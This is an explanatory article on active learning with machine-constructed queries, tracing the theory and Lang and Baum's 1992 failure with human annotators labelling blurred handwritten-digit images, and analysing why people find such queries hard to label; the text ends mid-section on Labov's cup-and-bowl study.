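# Why people find machine-generated queries hard to label, and what this means for human supervision of learning systems

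## What is a synthesised query, and why would a learner ask one?

Active learning is the branch of machine learning in which algorithms choose the examples they learn from. Most of these algorithms pick from existing data, but a few construct new examples and ask for the correct answer to each one. Such a question is called a synthesised query. In theory, the freedom to construct examples can cut the number of answers a learner needs from thousands to dozens, but somebody or something still has to give those answers. In 1992 Kevin Lang and Eric Baum used this method to train a neural network on handwritten characters, and the person answering could not reliably label the images that the learner had constructed. Their result has counted against the method ever since. It also raises the wider question of how much human judgement can teach a system that determines what people have to judge.

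### Labels, rules and boundaries

Supervised learning starts from labelled examples. Each example pairs an input, such as an email, with its correct label, such as "spam" or "not spam". The learner is a program that takes in these examples and returns a rule for labelling new inputs. Its designer chooses in advance the set of rules it may return, called the hypothesis class. If the inputs are points on a sheet of paper, one simple hypothesis class contains every rule that draws a straight line across the sheet and gives each side a different label. The line is the decision boundary, where the label changes. A rule's error, written ε, is the probability that it mislabels a new input from the same source as the examples.

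Theorists call whatever supplies the labels an oracle, whether it is a person, another program or a laboratory test. Human oracles, called annotators, are slow. Settles (2010), in *Active Learning Literature Survey*, cites an estimate that labelling recorded speech word by word can take ten times as long as the recording itself, and labelling the individual speech sounds can take 400 times as long, or nearly seven hours for one minute of sound. Making the recording costs almost nothing, so most of the theory counts labels and treats unlabelled inputs as free.

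Learners differ in how much control they have over which inputs get labelled. A passive learner receives labelled examples drawn at random. A stream-based learner sees random inputs one at a time and decides whether to ask for each one's label. A pool-based learner has a large collection of real, unlabelled inputs and can ask for the label of any of them. A learner that synthesises queries can ask about any input, including one it has constructed that the data source would never produce.

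Choosing which existing examples to label can help a learner a good deal, even if it doesn't invent new ones. Settles demonstrates this with 400 points in two overlapping clouds. After 30 labels on random points, the learner classified 70% of the rest correctly, compared with 90% after 30 labels on the points it was currently least certain about, which mostly lay close to its boundary. On real text, 2,000 internet posts about either baseball or hockey, the same strategy reached 81% accuracy after 30 labels, compared with 73% for random choice.

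The formal theory of such questions goes back to *Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988). The paper treats the thing to be learnt as an unknown set and defines several kinds of question about it. In a membership query, the learner names one element and the oracle says whether it belongs to the set. In an equivalence query, the learner proposes a whole set and the oracle either confirms it or returns a counterexample. A few working programs had already asked membership queries, but Angluin's framework made it possible to prove what a learner could achieve with them. In her poker example, the unknown set contains every pair of hands in which the first beats the second. A membership query might ask whether a pair of twos beats a pair of jacks, and the oracle would answer no.

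Poker suits this sort of learning because a card player can make sense of any two hands that a program can deal from one pack, however the program arrived at them. Angluin noted that other domains would be harder. Her example was X-rays of possible tumours, where a program might have difficulty producing a complete simulated image that showed the particular features it had identified as relevant.

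In a membership query, the learner asks for the label of one input of its choice. It may pick that input from an existing pool or construct it, and the query is synthesised if the learner constructed the input. Much of the literature uses "membership query" and "synthesised query" interchangeably.

### Finding a cut-off

The standard example of how a learner benefits from choosing its queries has one unknown, a cut-off between 0 and 1. Inputs are numbers in the same range. Every input below the cut-off has the label 0, and every input above it has the label 1. The learner has to find the cut-off to within 0.001.

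A passive learner gets labels on random numbers. The cut-off must lie between the highest input labelled 0 and the lowest input labelled 1, and this gap shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the number of labels, so the job takes on the order of 1,000 labels. Most of these labels add nothing. For example, once the learner knows the cut-off is between 0.6 and 0.7, nine in ten random inputs fall outside that range, where the learner can already predict the label.

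A learner that picks its own inputs asks about 0.5 first. If the label is 1, the cut-off lies below, and the next query is 0.25; if the label is 0, the next query is 0.75. Each answer halves the gap, so ten answers bring it down to 1/1024, just under the target. Freund, Seung and colleagues, in *Information, prediction, and query by committee*, describe this as the high-low game and report that after m labels the error falls like 2 to the power of minus m with bisection, and like 1/m with random inputs. Ten further labels therefore make the bisecting learner a thousand times more accurate, while a learner given random inputs would need a thousand times as many labels as it already had for the same gain.

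However, bisection does not need invented inputs. If a pool-based learner has 1,000 numbers sorted by size, the cut-off can fall in any of 1,001 positions among them. Ten labels are enough to find the right one, because the learner can always ask about the middle number in the remaining range. For a pool of 10,000, 14 labels are enough.

### Where only constructed queries help

The results differ when the inputs have two dimensions, for example when they are points in a square and the hypothesis class is all straight-line boundaries. In *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries*, Wang and Dughmi (2026) compare how the number of labels needed grows as the permitted error ε shrinks, for learners that must handle any distribution of inputs.

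| Way of learning | Cut-off on a line | Straight line in the plane |
|---|---|---|
| Passive | 1/ε | 1/ε |
| Choosing from a pool | log(1/ε) | 1/ε |
| Synthesising queries | log(1/ε) | log(1/ε) |

In the plane, the pool can lose its whole advantage over random labelling. Wang and Dughmi explain the loss using points on a convex curve. For example, put 1,000 pool points evenly round a circle of radius 1/4 in the middle of a square with sides of length 1. Because the circle bulges outward everywhere, a straight line can separate any single point from the other 999. Suppose that the true boundary either does this, so that exactly one point is positive, or misses the circle and leaves every point negative. A negative label then rules out only the point that was labelled, so in the worst case the learner has to query nearly all of them. If every point is equally likely to come up in future, missing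 the positive one means an error of 1/1000, so getting below that error takes about 1,000 labels.

A learner that may construct inputs can query points off the circle. A line that cuts off just one point on the circle still has a whole half-plane on its positive side, and that region widens with distance from the centre. A second circle with the same centre and twice the radius just fits into the square. If any pool point is positive, the positive side of the line covers more than a third of this outer circle's circumference, so at least one of three evenly spaced queries on it must be positive. Bisection along the outer circle then finds the two ends of the positive stretch, using about ten labels for each. That fixes the line closely enough to leave at most two candidates in the pool, and the learner asks about those directly. The learner needs about 25 labels instead of 1,000, and 23 of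 them are for places where no data point lies.

Wang and Dughmi also prove the logarithmic rate for arbitrary data in the plane. Their learner first draws a large sample of unlabelled points and finds a centrepoint, a spot such that every half-plane containing it also contains at least a third of the sample. It draws a box round the sample with the centrepoint in the middle and queries the four corners. If three corners share a label, every point in the triangle between them must share it too, because no straight line can separate a point inside a triangle from all three of its corners. At least a third of the sample lies in that triangle, so the learner gets those labels without querying any of the points. If the corners split two and two, three more queries, at the centrepoint and at the midpoints of two sides, determine the labels of at least a twelfth of the sample. Each round therefore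 uses at most seven labels and removes a fixed fraction of the points still in doubt, so the number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the sample size.

The number of labels needed grows slowly as the target error shrinks, but the constants in the guarantee are large. An error of 0.001 requires a sample of some 20,000 points if the proof's one unspecified constant is set to its minimum. Every seven labels remove a twelfth of the remaining points, so the guarantee comes to about 800 labels, which is hardly better than the order of 1,000 needed with a pool. For an error of one in a million, the same calculation gives about 1,400 labels, against on the order of a million with a pool. The proof is meant to be simple, and a procedure fitted to its problem, like the one on the two circles, needs far fewer labels. But constructing queries helps mainly when high accuracy is required.

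The pool's poor result is also a worst case. When the data are spread more smoothly, a learner that uses only real inputs can match the logarithmic rate. Freund and colleagues analysed a learner that receives a random stream of inputs. For each input, it picks two rules at random from all those that fit every label so far, and it asks for a label only if the two disagree. They proved that, for a broad family of smooth boundaries, its error falls exponentially with the number of queries, provided that the inputs and the possible target rules are also spread smoothly. So the exponential gap in the table arises in awkward arrangements such as the ring of points, and someone with a large, well-spread pool may never encounter it.

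For some hypothesis classes, choosing the queries helps little, whether the learner picks them from a pool or constructs them. Suppose the label is 1 inside some unknown stretch of the line and 0 everywhere else. The stretch may be arbitrarily short, and a query that misses it reveals almost nothing about its position. Wang and Dughmi show that neither method achieves the logarithmic rate for this class. Angluin had given the discrete version. If the unknown set contains a single string of n binary digits, each membership query may eliminate only one candidate, so the learner may need 2 to the power of n, minus 1, queries. For strings of 20 digits that is over a million. Which infinite classes do benefit is an open problem. Wang and Dughmi conjecture that they are the classes in which a fixed number of constructed queries can always halve the labellings still possible.

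All these results assume an oracle that is never wrong. Wang and Dughmi assume some rule in the class fits every answer, and leave mistaken answers to future work. The assumption matters because a learner that asks few questions relies heavily on each answer. If the cut-off is 0.3 and the oracle gives the wrong label for 0.5, bisection moves to the upper half and never returns; after nine correct answers, it settles on 0.5. In the procedure with the box, one wrong label for a corner can put false labels on a third of the sample.

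### Why the learner still has to look at data

An older theorem seems to contradict all this. Eisenberg and Rivest (1990), in *On the Sample Complexity of PAC-Learning Using Random and Chosen Examples*, proved that constructed queries cannot significantly reduce the total number of examples a learner needs. "PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct", which means that the learner must, with probability at least 1 − δ, return a rule with error below ε. The theorem applies to every class in which each rule has neighbours as close to it as one likes, including cut-offs and straight lines. For such classes the learner needs on the order of (1/ε) ln(1/δ) random examples, whether or not it can also construct its own. With ε at 0.001 and δ at 0.05, this is about 3,000 examples.

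*On the Sample Complexity of PAC-learning using Random and Chosen Examples* (Eisenberg, 1992) gives the full proof, in which an adversary sets the problem. Suppose the true cut-off is 0.3. The adversary picks a rival cut-off so close to 0.3 that the learner's examples, whether random or constructed, will almost certainly all miss the sliver between the two. The adversary then chooses one point inside the sliver and gives it a probability of ε, taking a little from everywhere else. That point now makes up a fraction ε of all inputs, so a learner that mislabels it has failed. Until a random draw lands there, no example the learner has received distinguishes the two cut-offs. The chance that m random draws all miss the point is (1 − ε)^m, and reducing this to about δ takes roughly (1/ε) ln(1/δ) draws. Constructed queries can't replace these draws, because the learner doesn't know where to aim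 them.

The same trick works against the bisecting learner in the high-low game. Ten labels locate the cut-off to within 0.001, but the learner's error is small only if few inputs fall in that remaining interval. If the data are concentrated there, its rule could be wrong half the time or more.

Eisenberg and Rivest's theorem is compatible with the logarithmic rate of Wang and Dughmi because Eisenberg and Rivest count every example, including the random draws, while Wang and Dughmi count only labels and let the learner draw any number of unlabelled inputs. Their procedure for the plane draws on the order of (1/ε) ln(1/ε) unlabelled points before it requests its few labels. They note that if the learner had neither samples nor prior knowledge of the distribution, an adversary could put all the probability on points the learner never asked about. Freund and colleagues had given the same reason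 in 1992, explaining that a random example provides information about both the correct label and the inputs that will turn up later, while a constructed example provides only the label.

Their own example, a high-low game with two cut-offs, shows that a query can be as informative as possible about the rule and still not help with the inputs that matter. Half of all inputs concern each cut-off. A learner that keeps halving the range that contains the first cut-off gains the maximum information from every answer, but its error stops falling because it has never asked about the second.

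Prior knowledge can replace random sampling. Eisenberg considers a learner that is guaranteed a smooth distribution, in which no interval of length a contains more than s times a of the probability, for some known s. The learner can then locate the cut-off with error at most ε using log₂(s/ε) constructed queries and no random inputs. For evenly spread data, s is 1, and an error of 0.001 takes ten queries. If some regions may be a hundred times denser than that, it takes 17. The same guarantee gives almost no help to a learner limited to random examples, which still needs on the order of 1/ε of them. Eisenberg extends the method to straight boundaries across a triangle and its higher-dimensional equivalents by bisecting along the edges. For a triangle with evenly spread data, her formula gives about 60 labels at an error of 0.001.

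### Oracles that need not recognise anything

These procedures generate queries in unusual places, at the corners of a box around the data or closer and closer to the boundary, which is not a problem for many oracles.

The best-known example is an automated laboratory that King, Whelan and colleagues (2004) built to investigate what genes do in yeast, described in *Functional genomic hypothesis generation and experimentation by a robot scientist*. Its software forms hypotheses that would explain the observations so far and devises an experiment to test them. A robot carries out the experiment, the software discards the hypotheses that the result contradicts, and the cycle repeats. In Settles's account, the input for each query is a growth medium mixed from chemical solutions, together with a particular yeast mutant, and the label is whether the mutant thrived.

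King and colleagues' method of selecting experiments cost a third as much as always running the cheapest experiment and a hundredth as much as choosing at random. It was also competitive with human performance. The team tested it on the pathway by which yeast makes aromatic amino acids, which they had already modelled in detail, so the figures measure how economically the system recovered parts of a known answer. In *The automation of science*, King, Rowland and colleagues (2009) report that a later system, the robot scientist Adam, generated its own hypotheses about yeast genes and tested them in the laboratory, and that the team confirmed its conclusions with manual experiments.

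A yeast culture will either grow or not, even if no one has seen the mixture before, and software can likewise return a label for an unfamiliar input. In *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction*, Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2019) point out that someone probing an online prediction service can submit any input. They consider query synthesis better suited to such automated oracles than to human annotators, who can find arbitrary inputs awkward to label.

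A person has to recognise what an input is meant to be before labelling it. Experiments and programs can go wrong, but they don't need to recognise an input to return a result. For example, yeast will either grow or not in a growth medium halfway between two others. But an image halfway between two handwritten letters may not be a letter, in which case an honest annotator has no label to give. Lang and Baum ran into this difficulty.

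## What did Lang and Baum try, and what went wrong?

Baum designed his algorithm to get around a computational obstacle in training neural networks, not to save labels, and he was willing to use thousands of them. After the algorithm worked very well with a computer supplying the answers, Lang and Baum tried it with people.

### The credit-assignment problem

The networks that Baum studied consist of threshold units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and outputs 1 if the total exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. With two inputs, the points where the total equals the threshold form a straight line, and the unit's output shows which side of the line a point is on. With three inputs the line becomes a plane, and with more it becomes a hyperplane, a flat surface in a space of higher dimension, or "plane" for short.

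A single unit can draw only one straight boundary. A two-layer network has several threshold units, called hidden units, that all receive the same input. An output unit then combines their 0s and 1s into a label. With three hidden units, for example, a network can mark out a triangle. Each hidden unit supplies one side, and the output unit returns 1 only if all three do.

The hard part is finding the weights from labelled examples. A label shows what the output unit should have returned, but not what each hidden unit should have returned. If a network with 50 hidden units mislabels a point, one or more of its 50 planes may be in the wrong place, and moving one changes where the others should go. This is the hidden-unit credit-assignment problem. Baum and Lang (1990), in *Constructing Hidden Units using Examples and Queries*, cite a proof that it makes training NP-hard even for networks with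 only two hidden units. Nobody knows a procedure that always finds suitable weights in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

Then as now, people usually trained networks with backpropagation, which starts from random weights and repeatedly adjusts all of them slightly to reduce the error on the examples. The network can get stuck at weights that no small adjustment improves, even though a much better set exists. Baum and Lang accepted that backpropagation did well on simple problems, but in their experience it failed on tasks that needed more than a handful of hidden units.

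### Finding a hidden unit by asking

Baum's answer was to find the hidden units one at a time, with the help of membership queries. Suppose that the labels come from a target network, which the learner can query but not inspect. Baum and Lang describe the following procedure for an input made up of n numbers:

1. Take one positive and one negative example from the training set. The target network labels them differently, so at least one of its hidden units must respond differently to the two. That unit's plane crosses the straight segment between them.
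2. Query the midpoint of the segment. If it is positive, a plane must cross the half that ends at the negative example; if it is negative, a plane must cross the other half. Keep that half and query its midpoint. After b queries, the learner knows the position of a crossing point to b bits, which means to within a fraction 1/2^b of the segment's length.
3. Take a small step away from the crossing point in a new direction, and search for the plane again from there. Repeat this until n points on the same plane are known.
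4. Solve n equations in n unknowns to obtain the weights of the hidden unit.
5. Start again with other pairs of examples to find the other hidden units.
6. Run the training examples through all the hidden units found, which turns each example into a string of 0s and 1s. Then compute output weights that give these strings the right labels. This last step is a linear programming problem, for which efficient methods exist.

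The geometry is easiest to follow with two inputs, x and y, where two points determine a line. Suppose a hidden unit's boundary is the line x + 2y = 1.2, and the learner starts from a negative example at (0, 0) and a positive one at (1, 1). The midpoint (0.5, 0.5) is positive and (0.25, 0.25) is negative, and further halving closes in on (0.4, 0.4), which is on the line. The learner then steps right to (0.5, 0.4) and searches downwards, meeting the line again at (0.5, 0.35). The line through these two points is the hidden unit's boundary.

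The method avoids credit assignment because the learner locates one plane at a time, directly from the answers. However, it needs many queries, since each point takes about b queries and each hidden unit takes n points. For an image of 16 by 16 pixels, n is 256, so eight bits of accuracy would require 256 × 8, or roughly 2,000, queries per hidden unit. (These numbers are an illustration and not those of the digit study.) An annotator who needed five seconds for each image would spend nearly three hours on one unit. Almost all of the 2,000 images would also lie very close to the decision boundary, because every search ends there.

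In *Neural net algorithms that learn in polynomial time from examples and queries*, Baum (1991) proved that his algorithm learns any target network with up to four hidden units in polynomial time. For larger networks, the guarantee fails because several planes may cross the segment between two examples, and the search finds only one of them. An adversary can therefore choose a network and data so that the learner keeps finding the same planes and misses the rest. Baum still thought the algorithm was likely to work well in practice, and he wrote in the abstract that queries seem to be available for most problems of interest, for example "by appeal to a human expert".

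### Tests with a computer as oracle

Baum and Lang had by then tested the method on three kinds of task, with a program giving the labels each time. In the first, the target was a randomly generated network. Backpropagation reached 97% accuracy in less than a day on a target with 20 inputs and 20 hidden units. On two larger targets, one with 100 inputs and 50 hidden units and the other with 200 inputs and 30 hidden units, it was stuck after 150 hours of computing time in states that accounted for only 90% of the training data. Query learning reached 99% accuracy on each of these larger targets in an hour and a half.

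They then raised the size to 200 inputs and 200 hidden units, well beyond the four hidden units covered by Baum's proof. In each of five trials, searching between 10,000 pairs of training examples revealed at least 197 of the 200 planes, and the finished network was right on 98% or more of new inputs. At eight bits per point, finding 197 planes in 200 dimensions takes more than 300,000 queries, far more than a person could have answered.

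Another task was parity, where the label depends on whether a string of 200 bits contains an odd or an even number of 1s. The algorithm needs to query points between these strings, such as a string with 0.5 in one position. The random networks gave labels for such points, but parity is not defined there. Baum and Lang therefore made up a definition, labeling these points with the output of a network known to compute parity correctly for ordinary strings. The network's 200 parallel planes cut the space into 201 slabs.

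With this definition, the learner searched between 30,000 pairs of random strings. It found only 46 of the 200 planes, but its network labelled 99.7% of new strings correctly after 30 minutes of computing time. Each plane separates strings with a particular number of 1s from strings with one more, and the learner had found those near the middle. About 99.9% of random 200-bit strings have between 77 and 123 ones, so the missing outer planes almost never matter. The paper gives no result for backpropagation on this task.

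In the two-spirals problem, 194 training points lie along two spirals that wind round each other, and the learner has to tell which spiral a point belongs to. The target is now a curved boundary rather than a network of threshold units. Each plane the algorithm finds is only a tangent to the curve. A curve has infinitely many tangents, so the learner can keep adding nearly identical hidden units. Baum and Lang tried two remedies. One rejected any new unit too similar to an existing one. The other searched first between examples that no hidden unit yet separated, and then between misclassified examples and nearby ones of the opposite class. They ran ten trials of each method and tested the results on 576 further points along the spirals.

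| Method | Hidden units | Errors on 576 test points |
|---|---|---|
| Queries alone | 90–160 | 70–136 |
| Queries, similar units rejected | 65–80 | 47–72 |
| Queries, two-stage search | 49–59 | 15–45 |
| Backpropagation | 60 | 80–125 |

All the networks built from queries labelled the training points perfectly. None of the ten backpropagation networks did, although 60 hidden units were more than enough. Backpropagation came much closer to success when Baum and Lang gave it hand-designed starting weights, so its worse result was partly due to starting with so little information.

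The spirals, like parity, needed an invented oracle. The 194 points come with labels, but the space between them does not, so Baum and Lang defined a function that labels every point in that space. In both tasks, somebody had decided in advance how to label inputs between the real examples, and a program could apply that decision consistently to any number of queries.

### The digits

Nobody had made such a decision for handwritten digits. Lang and Baum reported the attempt in *Query Learning Can Work Poorly when a Human Oracle Is Used*, a paper presented at a neural network conference in Beijing in 1992. Later writers usually give the paper at most a few sentences.

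Angluin, Kriķis and colleagues (1997) give the fullest of these accounts in *Malicious Omissions and Errors in Answers to Membership Queries*. They write that Lang and Baum tried to apply Baum's algorithm to handwritten digits but failed because the questions it generated were too difficult for people to answer reliably. A typical question showed something like a random-looking blur midway between a 5 and a 7, and people's answers were very inconsistent.

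The second step of the procedure causes the blur. If each input is the brightness of one pixel, the midpoint between two images is their pixel-by-pixel average, so the first query between a 5 and a 7 shows both digits on top of each other at half strength. The next query mixes them three to one. By the eighth query, successive images differ by 1/256 of the difference between the two originals. Where one original is black and the other white, the pixels change by only one shade of grey out of 256.

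Inconsistent answers especially harm this algorithm. Suppose people label clear images correctly but answer unpredictably within some blurred zone around the boundary. Bisection still ends somewhere in that zone, which might be good enough for a single point. But the learner needs n points to work out how the plane is tilted, and it finds the others by taking small steps from the first. In the example with two inputs, the correct points were (0.4, 0.4) and (0.5, 0.35). If mistaken labels put the second at (0.5, 0.4), only 0.05 from its correct position, the line through the two points is horizontal and about 27 degrees off. With steps of 0.01 instead of 0.1, an error of the same size could turn the line almost any way. Once the blurred zone is wider than the steps, the estimated tilt depends more on the annotator's mistakes than on the boundary.

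The method would fail even if annotators rarely made mistakes. An annotator who was right 99% of the time would still make about 20 mistakes in the 2,000 queries for one hidden unit when the images have 256 pixels.

In *Generative Adversarial Active Learning*, Zhu and Bento (2017) instead attribute Lang and Baum's poor results to images that people sometimes could not recognise. They reproduce some of the 1992 queries next to images from their own system. Settles had also blamed the images in his survey, saying that many contained no recognisable symbol, only artificial hybrids of characters with no natural meaning.

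These descriptions agree that people could not label the constructed images properly, but they differ on what went wrong. Angluin and colleagues describe inconsistent labeling and give the example of an image between two particular digits. Settles, like Zhu and Bento, says that the images showed no character at all. One annotator may see that an image is part 5 and part 7 but be unable to choose between them, while another may see only a smudge. More realistic images would help with the smudge, but a realistic image halfway between two digits could still be impossible to assign to either.

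The accounts also disagree about how often the images were unclear. Angluin and colleagues describe the blur as typical of the queries, Settles says many images were unrecognisable, and Zhu and Bento say the images were sometimes unrecognisable. People tend to drop these qualifications when they retell the story. In a one-line summary in his lecture slides, *Active Learning*, Ko (2016) says that the synthesised image had no recognisable symbols and does not mention that other images may have been clearer.

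Angluin and colleagues don't specify what they mean by "inconsistent". One person may have given different answers to the same image on different occasions, several people may have disagreed with one another, or each person may have answered steadily but in a pattern that no flat boundary could fit. The remedy depends on which of these happened. Asking again and taking the majority answer will help if one annotator wavers at random, but not if the answers are steady and don't fit a flat boundary. None of the later accounts gives an error rate, the number of annotators or the number of images, so we can't tell from them how severe the problem was.

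### How much one study can carry

The study does count heavily against Baum's expectation that human experts could answer his algorithm's queries in most problems of interest. Digits are about as easy a case as one could choose, since nearly every adult is an expert at reading them, and people still could not answer the queries. This one failure is enough to show that someone who can label real examples is not necessarily a reliable oracle for every input a learner can construct.

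Lang and Baum tested one kind of material and one algorithm, so it remains open whether people are bad at labelling synthesised queries in general. Their algorithm is unusually demanding. It constructs images by arithmetic on pixels, without any model of what handwriting looks like. It also needs thousands of crossing points, precise enough to fix a plane in as many dimensions as there are inputs. A learner that constructed its examples in some other way, or used a few queries well away from the boundary, would put much less strain on an annotator.

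The algorithm might have had trouble with digits even with a perfect oracle. In the 1990 tests on random networks, Baum and Lang knew that the target was made up of planes. The boundary between 5s and 7s may well be curved, like the one between the two spirals, and each hidden unit would then again be only a tangent to it. The best version of the method used 49 to 59 hidden units on the spirals, even with just two inputs and flawless answers. If 256-pixel digits needed no more than that, say 54, the method would require about 110,000 queries, or more than 150 hours of labelling at five seconds each.

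The later accounts support the view that people gave poor answers and that the attempt failed, but they don't show that it would have succeeded with good answers. Measuring how much of the failure was due to people would require giving the same queries to a program that already recognised digits and seeing whether the algorithm then succeeded. A second test could give the annotators badly written real digits to see whether the trouble comes from artificial images or from any image near a boundary. The later accounts mention neither test.

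Baum used queries to make training computationally feasible, whereas most interest in active learning comes from the wish to pay for fewer labels. Baum and Lang predicted in 1990 that methods such as theirs would be essential to the future of neural networks, but developers went on to train far larger networks with descendants of backpropagation. That removed the computational reason for asking people about thousands of blurred images, and a method meant to save labels would not use thousands of queries to place a single hidden unit.

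### The turn to real examples

Most later work in active learning has used real examples, but this approach predates the digit study, so it didn't begin as a response to it. Cohn, Atlas and Ladner published a preliminary version of their work on selective sampling, one of the main alternatives, in 1990, two years before Lang and Baum's paper. In the survey of related work in their 1994 paper, *Improving Generalization with Active Learning*, they discuss Baum and Lang's successful tests with computers but don't mention the digits.

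Selective sampling relies on what Cohn and colleagues call the region of uncertainty, which contains every input on which two rules disagree even though both fit all the labels so far. The learner draws unlabelled inputs at random, discards those outside the region and asks for labels for the rest.

For neural networks, the region is too complicated to compute exactly, so the researchers approximated it with a pair of networks. They trained both on the labelled data but pushed one to label as much of the remaining space as possible positive, and the other negative. The learner then asked only about inputs on which the two disagreed. On an artificial problem with 25 inputs, their fitted curves imply that the learner reached an error of 5% after about 140 labels, compared with about 390 for random examples. The gain was smaller on a more practical problem, predicting whether an electrical power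 system was at risk of overload. With 2,500 examples, the error fell from 4.82% to 4.21%.

Cohn and colleagues drew inputs from the data source because a learner that picks points freely may neglect the inputs that matter. If the learner already knows the distribution, their method lets it query points inside the region without waiting for data. Their argument did not address whether a person could make sense of those points.

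The case for query by committee was also theoretical. In this method, described in the previous section, the learner filters a random stream of inputs and asks for a label only when two randomly chosen rules disagree. Freund and colleagues noted in 1992 that in most earlier work on query learning, the learner constructed its own inputs. They doubted how far the successes of that work, including Baum's, would generalise, because each concerned one particular class of rules. They also cited Eisenberg and Rivest's theorem as a limit on what constructed queries can achieve.

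The digit study gave a practical reason for a change that was already under way. It also led some theorists to keep constructed queries and change the oracle instead. Angluin and colleagues cite it as their motivation for studying learners whose oracle may answer "I don't know" or give wrong answers. But researchers have mainly cited it as a reason to avoid synthesis. Balcan, Beygelzimer and Langford (2006) cite it in *Agnostic Active Learning* to support the claim that hired humans "have difficulty labeling synthetic examples". By then, a failure with one algorithm on handwritten digits was being cited as evidence about constructed inputs in general.

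Settles's survey spread this reading most widely. It introduces query synthesis first, tells the story of Lang and Baum, and then presents stream-based and pool-based learning as ways of dealing with the limitation they had found. This order introduces the field clearly, but it is misleading as history because selective sampling was already in print when Lang and Baum reported their failure. Ko's slides use the same example to warn that constructed queries can be awkward for human annotators.

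Balcan and colleagues point out a drawback of restricting the learner to real examples. A learner that may query anywhere can quickly find a plane that separates two classes in a high-dimensional space, but a learner limited to existing data can't do so if there are no data close to the boundary. The points on a circle in the previous section are an extreme case.

A pool can still contain confusing images. Any large collection of handwriting includes a few digits that could be read in two ways, and a learner that queries the examples it is least certain about will select those for the annotator. Balcan and colleagues describe most active learning strategies as "noise seeking", because the examples most informative about a boundary often have the least reliable labels.

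## Why do people find synthesised queries hard to label?

The blur between a 5 and a 7 that Lang and Baum's algorithm produced was a bad question for several reasons at once. It didn't look like handwriting, and it lay close to the boundary between two digits. Nobody had written it, either, so there was no fact about which digit the writer meant. Any of these could have made people's answers inconsistent, and fixing one would leave the others in place. Learners that work with text can run into a further problem, which is that there may be nothing to show the annotator at all. That makes four possible causes:

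- The input is off-distribution, so it resembles nothing in the real data, and a person may not recognise it as anything.
- The learner searches for the decision boundary, where one category shades into another and people find it hardest to choose.
- The question has no correct answer, or competent people answer it differently because they use the category differently.
- The learner works with numerical features, and the numbers it has chosen don't translate back into anything a person can see or read.

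### Inputs that don't look like anything

Averaging two images pixel by pixel overlays them, like a double exposure. If one handwritten 1 leans left and another leans right, their average is a faint X, even though both originals have the same label. People vary their handwriting by moving and bending strokes, but averaging leaves every stroke in place and fades it, so the result is rarely something a person would write.

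*Human-in-the-Loop Mixup* (Collins, Bhatt and colleagues, 2022) measured how people see such averages. Mixup is a training technique that blends two images and their labels in the same proportions, so a mix of 75% dog image and 25% aeroplane image gets the label "75% dog, 25% aeroplane". The researchers showed 81 people a total of 2,070 blends of small photographs, told them which two categories had gone into each blend, and asked them to estimate the proportions and state their confidence. Average confidence fell from 0.79 for blends of 90% and 10% to 0.63 for equal blends.

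The estimates often differed from the true proportions. People judged one equal blend of a bird and a cat to be 99% bird, and one equal blend of a car and a bird to be 87% car. The typical estimate followed an S-shaped curve, changing slowly near either original and faster around the middle. When a learner halves the distance between two images, the halfway point in pixels can therefore be far from the point where people switch from one label to the other. If that point shifts irregularly from one pair of images to the next, no flat boundary will fit people's answers.

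These participants had an easier task than someone labelling digits, because they already knew the two categories. The study isolates the effect of pixel averaging on what people see, but it can't fully explain why confidence fell. An equal blend is both the least like a photograph and the closest to the boundary between its two categories, and either could make people less sure.

An input can be far from a network's decision boundary and still mean nothing to a person, as *Controversial stimuli* (Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte, 2019) shows. To find out which image classifiers resemble human vision, the researchers looked for images on which two classifiers disagree. Their program started from random noise and adjusted the pixels step by step until one network confidently detected, say, a 7 and the other a 3. When both networks had learnt only to map images to labels, which is the usual kind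 of training, the finished images were meaningless to the researchers. One of these networks had been given extra training on pictures that weren't digits, but it still detected digits in images that people couldn't recognise.

The images were almost always recognisable digits when one of the two classifiers was a generative model, which represents what each digit looks like and labels an image by how well it fits. People usually gave these images the same label as the generative model. In one example, people and the generative model both labelled an image as a 7, while an ordinary network labelled it as a 3. An annotator could label that image easily, and the label would correct a confident mistake by the ordinary network.

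### Features that can't be turned back into examples

A learner usually receives each input as a list of numbers, called features, and may construct its queries in the same form. Pixels are convenient features because a screen can display any list of pixel values, however odd the picture. Zarecki and Markovitch (2018) point out in *Textual Membership Queries* that most features can't be converted back into something a person can examine.

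Their main example is the "bag of words", which records the words in a text but not their order. "Man bites dog" and "dog bites man" therefore have identical features. If the label is whether a dog bit somebody, the two sentences need different labels, so an annotator who saw only the features couldn't choose one. Other lists of features match no sentence, such as one that contains only the words "man", "dog" and "cat". Averaging can also produce impossible cases. The average of an email that contains the word "free" once and another that contains it twice would contain it one and a half times.

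Zarecki and Markovitch also use the digit study to illustrate this problem, but it is a poor example because Lang and Baum's annotators at least had images to look at. A learner whose queries would otherwise have no visible or readable form has to construct its examples as sentences from the start.

### Recognisable or not, borderline or not

Whether a person can recognise an input and whether the input lies near the learner's boundary are separate matters. All four combinations occur with digits:

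| | Far from the learner's boundary | Near the learner's boundary |
|---|---|---|
| **Recognisable** | A neatly written 7 that the learner confidently labels 7 | A realistic digit that the learner finds equally likely to be a 4 or a 9 |
| **Not recognisable** | Something like noise that a network confidently labels 7 | A double exposure of a 5 and a 7 |

The neat 7 is easy to label, but the learner gains almost nothing from the answer. The noise and the double exposure are both bad questions for a person, and keeping queries away from the learner's boundary would remove only the second of them. The realistic digit might be a good question or a bad one, because the boundary is only the learner's current estimate of where the labels change. An image can lie exactly on that boundary and still be an obvious 4 to people, which makes it an ideal query because the annotator can classify it and the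 learner can't. If people can't tell whether the digit is a 4 or a 9 either, the learner will gain little from their answers.

### How people answer at the edge of a category

When Angluin and colleagues described the digit study, they said such answers were to be expected because psychologists had found that people are usually inconsistent about exactly where a concept ends. Most of that research used everyday words and objects that participants could recognise, so those experiments separate the effect of the boundary from the effect of strange inputs.

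In the early 1970s, the linguist William Labov showed people drawings of vessels and asked what they were. Like synthesised queries, the drawings were constructed, although they were easy to recognise. A course handout, Université Sorbonne Nouvelle's *Sémantique distributionnelle*, reproduces his results for "cup" and "bowl". People's choice of word varied with the vessel's relative diameter and with what they imagined inside it, and they were more likely to call it a bowl if they imagined food in it. Labov also derived a mathematical definition of "cup" from the answers, according to an essay quoted in Improbable Research's *Is it a Mug or Cup?* (2017). The effect of the contents is a problem for a learner because the position of the boundary depends on something the drawing doesn't show, and two annotators who imagine different contents can label the same picture differently.

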